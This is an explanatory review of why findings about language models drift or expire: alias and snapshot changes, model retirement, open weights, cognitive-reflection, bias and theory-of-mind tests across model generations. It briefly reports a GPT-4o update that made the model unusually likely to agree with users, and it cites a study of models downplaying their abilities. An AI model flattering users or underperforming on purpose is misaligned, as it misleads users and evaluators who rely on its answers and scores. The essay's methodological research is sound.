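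GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime questions rose from 49.6% in March to 76.2% in June, partly because it began to reason before answering. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the opposite conclusion, and the scoring counted the "No". The format of replies also affected the paper's original programming scores. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the newer GPT-4 added explanatory text around its code, and the study counted the reply as a failure because the text and code together wouldn't run as a program.

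The changes were much larger than chance variation between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version the same questions again, its answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Between March and June, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers about happy numbers changed. But such large changes may be unusual. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier project, ChatLog, that tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found that most shifts were smaller than 5%.

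### Names that lead to a different model

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that anyone could request by name, so neither model had changed. The drift affected people who used an alias, because OpenAI decided which snapshot the alias pointed to. In April 2025, for instance, an update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT unusually likely to agree with users, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

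Later studies have found drift under aliases too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Over 18 months, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, repeatedly asked GPT models to predict the same compounds' bandgap, a property that helps determine how well a material conducts electricity. They report that each model's typical error differed from its own average by as much as 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a model they had trained further on the task, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

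The study attributes the 43% to a change that OpenAI made on 20 November 2024, a date that also appears in the name of a GPT-4o snapshot. The smaller figures are harder to interpret. The largest deviation tends to grow by chance alone as more dates are tested, and the study doesn't compare these figures with the variation between runs on a single day.

An alias doesn't necessarily point to the newest snapshot, either. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names 69,600 times between March and May 2026, and recorded the label OpenAI attached to each reply to identify the setup behind it. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 labels with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the November 2024 snapshot, so it almost certainly pointed to the August one.

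### Different behaviour from fixed weights

Requesting a snapshot avoids this problem, but the provider can still change the system prompt, the rules for how long the model reasons, or the filters that block some requests. Any of these changes can affect a score even if the weights stay the same. If a new filter blocked two of the 40 false-belief items and the scoring counted refusals as wrong, a model that had answered both correctly would lose five percentage points.

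*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) asked models to judge moral dilemmas, with many variations in how they had to answer. It compared replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, using 768 matched trials and the same model name, which Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with any reasoning, at low effort | 59% | 0% |
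| Effect of the order of the options, reasoning off | 0.176 | 0.091 |
| Effect of asking "approve" or "oppose", reasoning off | 0.273 | 0.273 |

*The last two rows give the size of each effect, without its direction.*

The model stopped reasoning at the low setting, and the effect of option order fell by about half. The estimate for option order rests on only 11 matched groups of trials, but two larger comparisons found that the effect fell by 41% to 48%. The effect of asking whether the model approved or opposed did not change, so a researcher who tracked only that effect would have concluded that the model was stable. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary medicine during this period.

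Even at maximum effort, the model behaved differently in August than in June. It produced about 80% as much reasoning, but it now reasoned on every trial.

Huang couldn't tell which part of the service had changed. Anthropic says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of such surprises, but describes the differences as minor. Losing all reasoning at one setting is a major change for a study of how reasoning affects moral judgment.

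Other models were steadier. When Huang repeated identical prompts two to four weeks apart, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 97.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated only 85.6% of its answers after 3 to 14 days, but its average position on the dilemmas hardly changed. At those rates, on a 40-item test, Sonnet 4.5 would change about one answer every two reruns and Luna about six every rerun. Six changed answers would therefore be strong evidence that Sonnet 4.5 had drifted, but no evidence that Luna had.

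Software on the researcher's own computer can also change the prompt. Huang intercepted the requests that command-line programs send to the models. By default, Anthropic's program added descriptions of 30 tools and a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering to each dilemma. Even at its minimum setting, it added about 500 characters. An update to such a program could be mistaken for drift in the model. In Huang's comparison, the added text was the same in June and August except for dates and version numbers, so it probably didn't cause the difference between the two months.

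A second report of drift within a snapshot is less convincing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to evaluate other AI agents. The effect under study averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and the paper concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation. But eight exact zeros could also result if requests failed or a program stopped reading the replies correctly, as happened to GPT-5.4 in the cybersecurity audit.

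The labels that Ristea and Mavroudis collected show that the setup around a snapshot changes often. The steadiest of the six model names, a snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different labels in two months, and the most common one appeared on only 18.8% of its replies. A new label may reflect only different hardware or software, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the answers changed. OpenAI has since marked the label as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface, so outsiders now have even less information about these changes.

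Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that providers could run models on secure hardware that signs each reply with proof of the exact configuration. Researchers could then check that two results came from the same system. Providers would have to cooperate and would need equipment they don't yet have at that scale.

### When the provider retires the model

Drift makes a result harder to repeat, and once the model is retired, the result can't be repeated at all. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to that model return an error after retirement. An earlier version of the document listed a notice period of at least six months.

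Sixty days is short compared with the time it takes to review and publish a paper. Anthropic retired claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 on 19 February 2026, exactly a year after the date in its name. If a team had spent six months on an experiment with that model and another six getting it published, other researchers would have had no time to replicate it before the model was retired.

OpenAI has also shortened the notice it gives before shutting down models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a September 2025 notice that a group of older models would close over the next six to twelve months. In a 2026 email, which a user posted as *Deprecation notice*, the company gave three to six months for another group. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 10 December 2026, after 16 months. In a forum post about the notice, *Clarification needed*, a customer asked whether only the dated snapshot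 of GPT-5 mini would disappear or the alias too. If the alias survived and pointed to a newer snapshot, old test programs would still run but would test a different model.

A model can also disappear from one product and remain in another. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026 but kept them available to developers through its API, the interface that programs use. Researchers could still test those models, but no longer in the form most people had used.

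Retiring a snapshot also prevents some comparisons. Suppose a newer snapshot answers 36 of the 40 false-belief items correctly, and the old one answered 30. If the earlier researchers saved every reply, others can still compare the two snapshots item by item. But they can't test the old snapshot on new paraphrases or check whether a different prompt would have raised its score to 36. Both GPT-3.5 snapshots in the 2023 study are no longer available, so nobody can run these checks on them.

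Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes them away from researchers, but says it needs the computing capacity for new releases. It has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make old models available again, which would allow replication. For now, the promise doesn't give outsiders access.

### The case for open weights

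An open-weight model avoids most of these problems because anyone can download its weights and keep a copy that the provider can't change or switch off. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can, and to explain why if they don't.

They give two further reasons to use open-weight models. Researchers can run these models without hidden system prompts or filters, so they know the behaviour comes from the model itself. They can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible continuation. In one example, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. With an open-weight model, a researcher can check whether "leaves" is more probable than "water", even if the model would have written neither. Asking a closed model which word makes more sense also tests how well it answers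 questions.

The same open weights can give different results depending on the hardware, software versions and quantization (storing the weights with less precision to save memory). Large models also need expensive computers, so some researchers rent access from another company and have to trust it to run the original weights. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that these hosts may serve a compressed or otherwise modified version under the same name.

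The biggest drawback of using only open-weight models is that the strongest models are closed. Michaelov and colleagues reply that reported performance alone isn't a good reason to choose a closed model, because the reports have the same problems with changing versions and hidden components. This is a good argument for studies of language models in general, if an open-weight model can do the task. It is much weaker for studies of what the best current systems can do or how a product treats its users. For example, if an open-weight model fails the false-belief items, we still don't know whether a stronger closed model would pass them.

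Besides existence proofs, Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for finding solutions that others can check, such as mathematical proofs, which remain valid after the model is gone. They also accept research on the effects of deployed products, which has to use the products themselves. But checking a claim about how often a model succeeds requires running the model again, so a researcher could give the same items to a closed model and an open-weight one. The closed model's results would show what a leading system did at the time, and later researchers could still reproduce the open-weight model's results.

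## Do findings survive the next model release?

A new release usually has a new name, so people know the model has changed, but they often apply old findings to it anyway. Someone who read in 2022 that language models fall for trick questions may still believe it, even though developers have since replaced every model that showed the problem.

Researchers have given the cognitive reflection test to several generations of language models, and the title and conclusion of one well-known study changed as new models came out.

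### The bat and the ball

In the test's best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

so the ball costs 5 cents. Psychologists use such items to test whether people check an intuitive answer before giving it. An answer of 10 cents suggests that someone followed the intuition, while an answer of 30 cents suggests some other mistake. Researchers therefore count intuitive errors separately from other errors.

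The test has two other types of item. In one, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in 5 minutes, though the tempting answer is 100 minutes. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake after 48 days, so it covers half the lake after 47 days, though the tempting answer is 24.

*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) used 50 new variants of each of three problem types, because the original problems were probably in the models' training data. In one variant, a rice cooker and a food processor together cost $200, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker costs $80, but OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, answered $160. It gave the intuitive but wrong answer to 86.7% of the 150 variants and the right answer to 5.3%.

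Weak arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the "more than" phrase from the price questions, the model got all of them right. But the altered questions were easier than the originals, so the result shows only that the model could do simple sums.

The study also included 50 semantic illusions, which are questions with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. Text-davinci-003 answered 10.5% of all 200 tasks correctly, ChatGPT 79.5% and GPT-4 97%.

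### A paper that changed with the models

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) posted the first version of their paper in December under the title *Machine intuition*. They tested only text-davinci-003 and concluded that people might have to expect machines to behave intuitively. By June 2023, Hagendorff and Fabi had results for ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the full title of their new paper ended with "and Disappeared in GPT-4". The three also added results for the newer models to the 2022 paper and retitled it *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*.

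Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) published the journal version in October as *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, and the rest of the title added that ChatGPT no longer showed them. The version from ten months earlier had presented the finding as one about machines in general, but the new title limited it to models that OpenAI had already replaced.

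The result for text-davinci-003 held up, but it did not extend to later models. In the journal version, intuitive errors made up less than 5% of the replies from the smallest early models, which mostly gave answers that fitted no pattern. The share rose to 21% for a larger GPT-3 model and to between 70% and 90% for the largest ones, compared with 55% for people. A researcher who tested all these older models and extended the trend would have predicted even more intuitive errors from the next release, but the share fell to 15% for the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and to zero for GPT-4.

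The scores also changed between the two 2023 papers, even for models with the same name.

| Model | Correct in June paper | Correct in October paper |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 10.5% | 8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 79.5% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 94% |

*All 200 tasks. The October figures combine the separate scores for reflection items and semantic illusions.*

The tasks were not identical, because a program generated many of the items in the later paper. ChatGPT may have changed too. The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is too large for either difference to explain, but ChatGPT's 79.5% clearly depended on the details of the test.

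Changing the prompt also produced some of the improvement without a new model. When Hagendorff and Fabi put 45 solved examples before each question, text-davinci-003 got 77.5% of the tasks right, almost the same as ChatGPT. For the reflection items, the examples may have taught it a shortcut. The answer to a widget question is always the duration given in the question, and two examples raised accuracy on that type from 2% to 92%. Semantic illusions have no such shortcut, yet ten examples raised accuracy on them from 18% to over 64%. The older model evidently had the knowledge to spot many of the false assumptions but rarely did so without examples.

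Unlike GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually wrote out their reasoning, but this explains only part of their success. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer, its accuracy on the reflection items fell from 95% to 88%, and 10% of its answers were now intuitive errors.

### Have the errors gone in 2026?

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports that current commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic cognitive tests. The paper says this in one sentence, without figures, but it is what one would expect from GPT-4's results in 2023.

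Avena and colleagues' main experiment suggests that some of that success came from the models recognizing familiar problems. The researchers gave probability problems to eight pairs of models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises but 59% on 20 problems with a misleading intuitive answer. The models solved famous paradoxes almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers hid the same problems in unfamiliar stories.

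One of the new stories altered the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant should then switch doors. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a sheep worth a fortune. The contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens a door at random from the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary one.

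The host was certain to reveal the ordinary sheep if the contestant had first chosen the valuable one, but would have revealed it only half the time if the contestant had chosen the car. The first case is therefore twice as likely, so the contestant should stay. Several models still recommended switching, a mistake similar to the one a model might make by answering "the drawer" after Anna has watched Ben move her keys.

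The 59% figure is rough because it comes from only 20 problems, and some of the disguised problems may simply be harder. The best model scored 84%, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. The drop still matters for the cognitive reflection test because the variants that Hagendorff and colleagues wrote have been public for years, so a perfect score on them today could come partly from memory.

The errors can also return when a model is prompted to simulate people while taking the test. In an experiment described in *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no intuitive errors under this condition. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, made them in 33.3% of its answers on one version of the test, the same rate as people after an adjustment for familiarity with the items. GPT-5.6 Sol made one in 2,400 answers.

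Turning off Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning removed most of its errors. More thought should prevent this error in people, so the newer model was probably working out what a person would say. Half of its simulated people scored full marks, so it did not reproduce how errors are spread among real people. The result is weak evidence of how Claude Sonnet 5 would answer the bat-and-ball question if asked directly, but it shows that a newer model can make an error that its predecessor avoided under the same kind of prompt.

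### Biases without a wrong answer

The cognitive reflection items have correct answers, and developers work hard to make models answer correctly. Many other biases affect judgments with no single correct answer. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number pulls someone's estimate towards it.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the choice. The model chose from a numbered scale, and the bias score was

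bias = k × (average choice with the detail − average choice without it) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the same direction as in people. On an 11-option scale, a score of 0.1 is a shift of one step.

| Bias | What moves people's choices | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number | +0.163 |
| Framing | Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss | −0.336 |
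| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than equal gains | −0.586 |
| Confirmation | Evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 |
| Escalation of commitment | Having already invested in a plan | −0.070 |
| Availability | Examples that come easily to mind | −0.035 |

With five decisions per bias, only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable. The anchoring effect persisted in models from 2025, but the framing effect reversed. A study that tested only for the human framing effect would have found it absent and missed that framing still changed the models' answers.

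Kraishan also tested whether more reasoning reduced bias and found no reliable decrease in any model. But the token limits, set at 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192, gave limited control over how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens under all three limits, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model often exceeded the lowest limit. The result therefore covers fairly short reasoning, and longer reasoning might have a different effect.

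Whether a question has a correct answer doesn't fully predict whether newer models will still show a bias on it. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still showed availability bias on questions about word frequency, which have correct answers. On a logic task that tests for confirmation bias, the models did better than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. Kraishan found no reliable availability bias, but used management decisions instead of word-frequency questions, so whether the bias appears depends on the task as well as the model.

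### Social bias fell and then rose

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, one measure of social bias improved and then became worse than at the start. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) asked 12 models to invent diverse user profiles, collected 10,000 from each, and measured how strongly name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation predicted social class, education, occupation and main interest.

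Their measure was Cramér's V, which is 0 when two features are unrelated and 1 when the link is as strong as possible:

V = √(χ² / (N × min(r − 1, c − 1)))

N is the number of profiles, and r and c are the numbers of categories for the two features. χ² is the sum of (actual count − expected count)²/expected count over every combination of categories, where the expected count is what we would see if the features were unrelated. For example, a model might invent 50 women and 50 men, and make 30 of the women and 20 of the men nurses and the rest engineers. If gender made no difference, each of the four groups would have 25 people, so χ² is 4 × 5²/25 = 4, and V is √(4/100) = 0.2.

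Cao and colleagues rescaled V so that a score above 1 exceeds the usual threshold for a large effect.

| Model | Average of all 16 pairs | Ethnicity and occupation | Gender and social class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.803 | 1.132 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4 | 0.707 | 1.064 | 0.358 |
| GPT-4o | 0.678 | 0.796 | 0.542 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.838 | 1.095 | 0.497 |
| GPT-5 | 0.950 | 1.368 | 0.398 |

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on 13 of the 16 pairs, even though OpenAI had appeared to be steadily reducing the problem up to GPT-4o. The three exceptions were the links between gender and social class, gender and education, and ethnicity and social class.

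The measure shows that ethnicity predicts occupation in the invented profiles, but not whether this association is a harmful stereotype, because it doesn't test whether the pattern demeans anyone or matches a real population. The profiles came from one short prompt. Asking models to act as an expert in user research or to avoid stereotypes made no significant difference to the scores. The study's results for the GPT models may therefore hold for at least a few similar prompts, but they provide little evidence of how the models treat real users.

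### Does prompting advice age?

Advice on how to write prompts is also based on results from particular models. Telling a newer model to reason step by step may add nothing if it already does so. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested this on three pairs of older and newer models, using 218 Python programming tasks from an earlier study.

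Rudyk and colleagues wrote five prompts for each task. One gave only the task, and another added two examples. A third asked for step-by-step reasoning, a fourth also showed correct and incorrect explanations, and a fifth asked the model to express its reasoning in code. Running each prompt three times on each of six models produced 19,620 replies. They dropped 23 tasks for which at least one reply had no usable code, which left 195 tasks and 17,550 replies.

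| Model | Task only | Two examples | Step by step | Right and wrong explanations | Reasoning in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.9% | 46.2% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.4% | 43.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 36.9% | 34.9% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3% | 38.1% | 36.8% | 39.7% | 36.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.7% | 38.5% | 38.1% | 36.9% | 37.4% |
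| Mistral-Large | 40.7% | 45.5% | 39.1% | 45.6% | 39.0% |

*Share of the 195 tasks solved, averaged over three runs.*

The pass rates only partly support Rudyk and colleagues' conclusion that structured prompts lost value for newer GPT models but kept it for Qwen. Adding two examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score by 4.3 points and GPT-4o's by 1.2, but the right and wrong explanations helped GPT-4o slightly more than GPT-3.5. Three of the four structured prompts lowered Qwen2's score and the fourth hardly changed it, so there was little value to keep, though two of them helped Qwen2.5. Step-by-step prompting helped the small Mistral model and hurt the large one, which has about 17 times as many parameters, so size may matter more than age in that pair.

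The differences are also small. Adding examples raised GPT-4o's score by about three points less than it raised GPT-3.5's, a difference of six tasks out of 195. In the original study, GPT-4o solved 47.7% of the same tasks when prompted with the task alone and 51.6% with examples. That gain of 3.9 points is almost as large as GPT-3.5's in the replication. The apparent decline could therefore come from a difference between the original and replication setups, or from a change to the hosted model that left its name the same.

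The study is evidence against copying a prompt from one model to another without testing it, because the same instruction helped some models and hurt others. It is only weak evidence that any one technique becomes less effective on newer models.

### New papers about old models

The newest GPT model in this 2026 paper is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Rudyk and colleagues had a good reason for using older models, because they wanted models whose training data ended before the programming tasks became public in February 2024. But their results can't show how GPT-6 responds to the same prompts.

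*When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. The annual median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026. More careful studies may describe older models. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median preprint named a model family released three months earlier, while the median randomised trial used one that was 21 months old.

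Benchmark scores can change a lot in eighteen months. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which a model has to work out a rule from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, though partly because the setup changed.

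The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same announcement reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so scores can differ by about a factor of two even between leading models of the same period.

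### Which findings expire first?

Claims that AI cannot do something are the most fragile, because a single success refutes them. "No model can solve more than a few per cent of ARC-AGI-2" was a fair summary in May 2025 and badly wrong 18 months later. Such a claim may even be wrong when published. For example, text-davinci-003 looked unable to solve reflection items until it was given examples.

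Some failures do persist across releases. GPT-4o solved almost the same share of the programming tasks as GPT-3.5 when the prompt contained only the task, and the newer models in the TASTE rerun still scored no better than chance. A low score today is weak evidence of whether next year's models will fail or succeed, so a researcher who predicts that models will keep failing needs a reason besides the fact that current models fail.

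Claims of ability last longer, because a model's success still counts after its developer retires the model. Successors should also usually manage the same task, since developers want to keep such abilities. For example, GPT-4 had nearly mastered the cognitive reflection test in 2023, and Avena and colleagues found no return of the classic errors in 2026. But success on a task may not show the broader ability it suggests. A model that knows the answer to the Monty Hall problem may not be able to work out the probabilities when the story changes, and its successor may have the same weakness.

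Findings about tendencies are the hardest to apply to later models, because tendencies don't change in a consistent direction. Intuitive errors became more common as models grew larger, then almost vanished, but returned in a model that was simulating people. Anchoring remained in later models, the framing effect reversed, and the associations in invented profiles weakened for two releases and then became stronger than before. In at least two of these cases, extending the trend up to one release would have given the wrong prediction for the next.

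A new model release doesn't make an old measurement false. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) separates historical measurements from claims about what AI can do now, and recommends updating only the claims that depend on the newest models. For example, it is still true that text-davinci-003 gave the intuitive answer to 86.7% of these items, but the claim that language models reason like hasty people needed checking as soon as ChatGPT appeared.

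*Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in a sample of evaluation papers stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The median paper had also tested models weaker than the best available at the time. A reader can often correct an overly general conclusion by adding the name and date of the model tested.

Findings about a model's tendencies have to be tested again on each new version. A company that chose GPT-4o to invent characters because its association scores were low could not assume that GPT-5 would score as low, since GPT-5's average was 40% higher. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend auditing a model for bias before and after every upgrade.

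## Does a result from a few models hold for their family, or for language models in general?

An audit of GPT-5 shows how GPT-5 behaves, but researchers often want to draw wider conclusions, because nobody can test every model and many studies cover only a handful. Psychologists do something similar when they test a few hundred students and write about people in general. Unlike psychologists, however, researchers who test language models usually don't know even roughly what population their sample comes from.

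### What would a representative sample of models be?

A pollster can draw names at random from an electoral register, but language models have no such list, and it isn't obvious what one should include: the models released so far, the ones people use today, or every model that someone could train. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding this. Researchers tend to test models that are famous, cheap or free to download.

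Trott describes a model by its architecture (which includes its size), its training data and its initial parameters (the random numbers from which training starts). Anyone who applies a finding about one model to another assumes that the differences between the models don't affect the finding. For a finding about a small Llama model to hold for a large one, size must not matter, and for it to hold for a Qwen model, the training data must not matter either. Even training the same model again might produce different behavior, because training would start from different random numbers.

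Developers rarely release more than one training run of a model, so the effect of the starting numbers is hard to measure. Pythia, a family of small open models, is an exception, with nine runs at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott used these runs to study attention heads, the components that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word. Heads that concentrate on the immediately preceding word appeared after about 1,000 training steps across runs, and the training step alone explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the runs showed this pattern. The position of these heads inside the model varied much more between runs.

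A single run would therefore have been a safe basis for generalizing about when these heads form, but not about where. Pythia models are tiny and the component is very simple, so this doesn't show how much psychological test scores would vary between runs.

### Related models count as fewer than their number

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for cognitive biases, but about half of them come from two model families. Thirteen are Alibaba's Qwen models or derived from them, and another ten are Meta's Llama models or derived from them. If something in Qwen's training data makes a model resist anchoring, all 13 may resist it for that reason, and their agreement would be weak evidence about other models.

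The design effect, which showed how little 16 passages from one scenario add, also applies to models. Suppose a study has 41 models from five families of roughly equal size, and the results of two models from the same family have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 7.2 × 0.5 = 4.6, so the 41 models provide about as much information as nine unrelated ones. Adding more models from the same five families could never raise that number above ten.

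Separate model families aren't fully independent of each other, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. When models from four companies make the same mistake, the cause may be the text they share.

Related models are better for some questions, though, such as how a model's size affects its results. Comparing a Qwen model with a Llama model ten times as large mixes the effect of size with the effects of every other difference between the two companies' methods. Two Qwen models of different sizes from the same release have far fewer other differences.

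### The false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to track what others believe, want and feel. Research on whether language models have it shows how far people can overgeneralize from one or two models.

The story about Anna's keys is an unexpected transfer task, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. In the other common version, the unexpected contents task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside, and the participant must say what she believes is in the bag. In both tasks the right answer differs from the facts, so a participant who just reports where the keys are or what the bag contains will fail.

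Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several models 40 theory-of-mind tasks. The first GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, which Kosinski compared with children of three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, comparable with six-year-olds. Text-davinci-003, which did badly on the cognitive reflection test, scored 93%, the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*.

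A model that had only learned to name the wrong place would pass every one of these stories. Kosinski therefore made the test much stricter in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). Each task now has a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character knows the truth, and reversed versions of all four. A model has to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks from scratch so that models couldn't have memorised them (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

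Text-davinci-003's score fell from 93% to 20%. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024) cites scores of 35% for this model and 90% for GPT-4, which seem to come from an intermediate version of the results. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do.

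Like the worst-case scores for reworded questions, the strict rule exaggerates the gap between the two models. If errors were independent, a model that got 90% of the prompts right would solve about 19% of the tasks, and one that got 98% right would solve about 72%. So text-davinci-003 may have answered most of the prompts correctly even though it solved only 20% of the tasks.

### A transparent bag

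*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) responded to Kosinski's original claim by changing the stories so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. Ullman tested the best model from Kosinski's study, a version of GPT-3.5, and recorded the probability of each completion of a sentence such as "She believes that the bag is full of".

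| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam trusts has told her what is in the bag | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| John's cat is in a transparent box, not an opaque one | 94% |
| The cat sits on the box, not in it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
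| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself | 99% |

*The wrong answer is "chocolate" in the first four rows and the cat's original place in the others.*

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but gets 213 × 261 wrong. Its score is about 99%, yet it has evidently not learned a general method of multiplication.

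These altered items changed what Sam could see or already knew, but GPT-3.5 still gave its earlier answer, which was now wrong. This shows that its earlier success didn't depend on working out those facts.

The failures don't show which part of the reasoning went wrong. A model might track beliefs well but fail to connect "transparent" with being able to see inside. Ullman similarly notes that the model may have misunderstood the scene in the cat-on-the-box example. Eight hand-picked changes also can't establish a failure rate. At least one result depended on formatting. With the transparent bag, the model completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn", but it had earlier answered "chocolate" when there was a stray extra space before one sentence.

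Ullman reasonably expected weaker models to fail if this one did. This model's failure doesn't imply that stronger models would also fail, and Ullman predicted that later ones might well pass.

### Why positive and negative claims coexist

Two years later, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argued in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. Researchers who say that models have it usually mean that the models give the same answers as people, while those who deny it usually mean that the models don't reach those answers by the same kind of computation. Both sides can be right about the same model, because different computations can produce the same answers. For example, a table of stored products gives the same answers as someone who can multiply, as long as nobody asks for a product that isn't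 in it.

Hu and colleagues prefer the stricter meaning, but they warn that tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model may succeed because its developer trained it on the published items, or because it relies on word associations. If Anne left her fork in the kitchen and someone moved it to the bedroom, a model that ignores Anne is still likely to answer "kitchen", because forks are associated with kitchens. A model may also fail because an altered story is longer and requires more than an understanding of beliefs. People do worse on such stories too, though not as badly as the models in a comparison that Hu and colleagues cite. Like Ivanova, they therefore recommend testing people on the same items.

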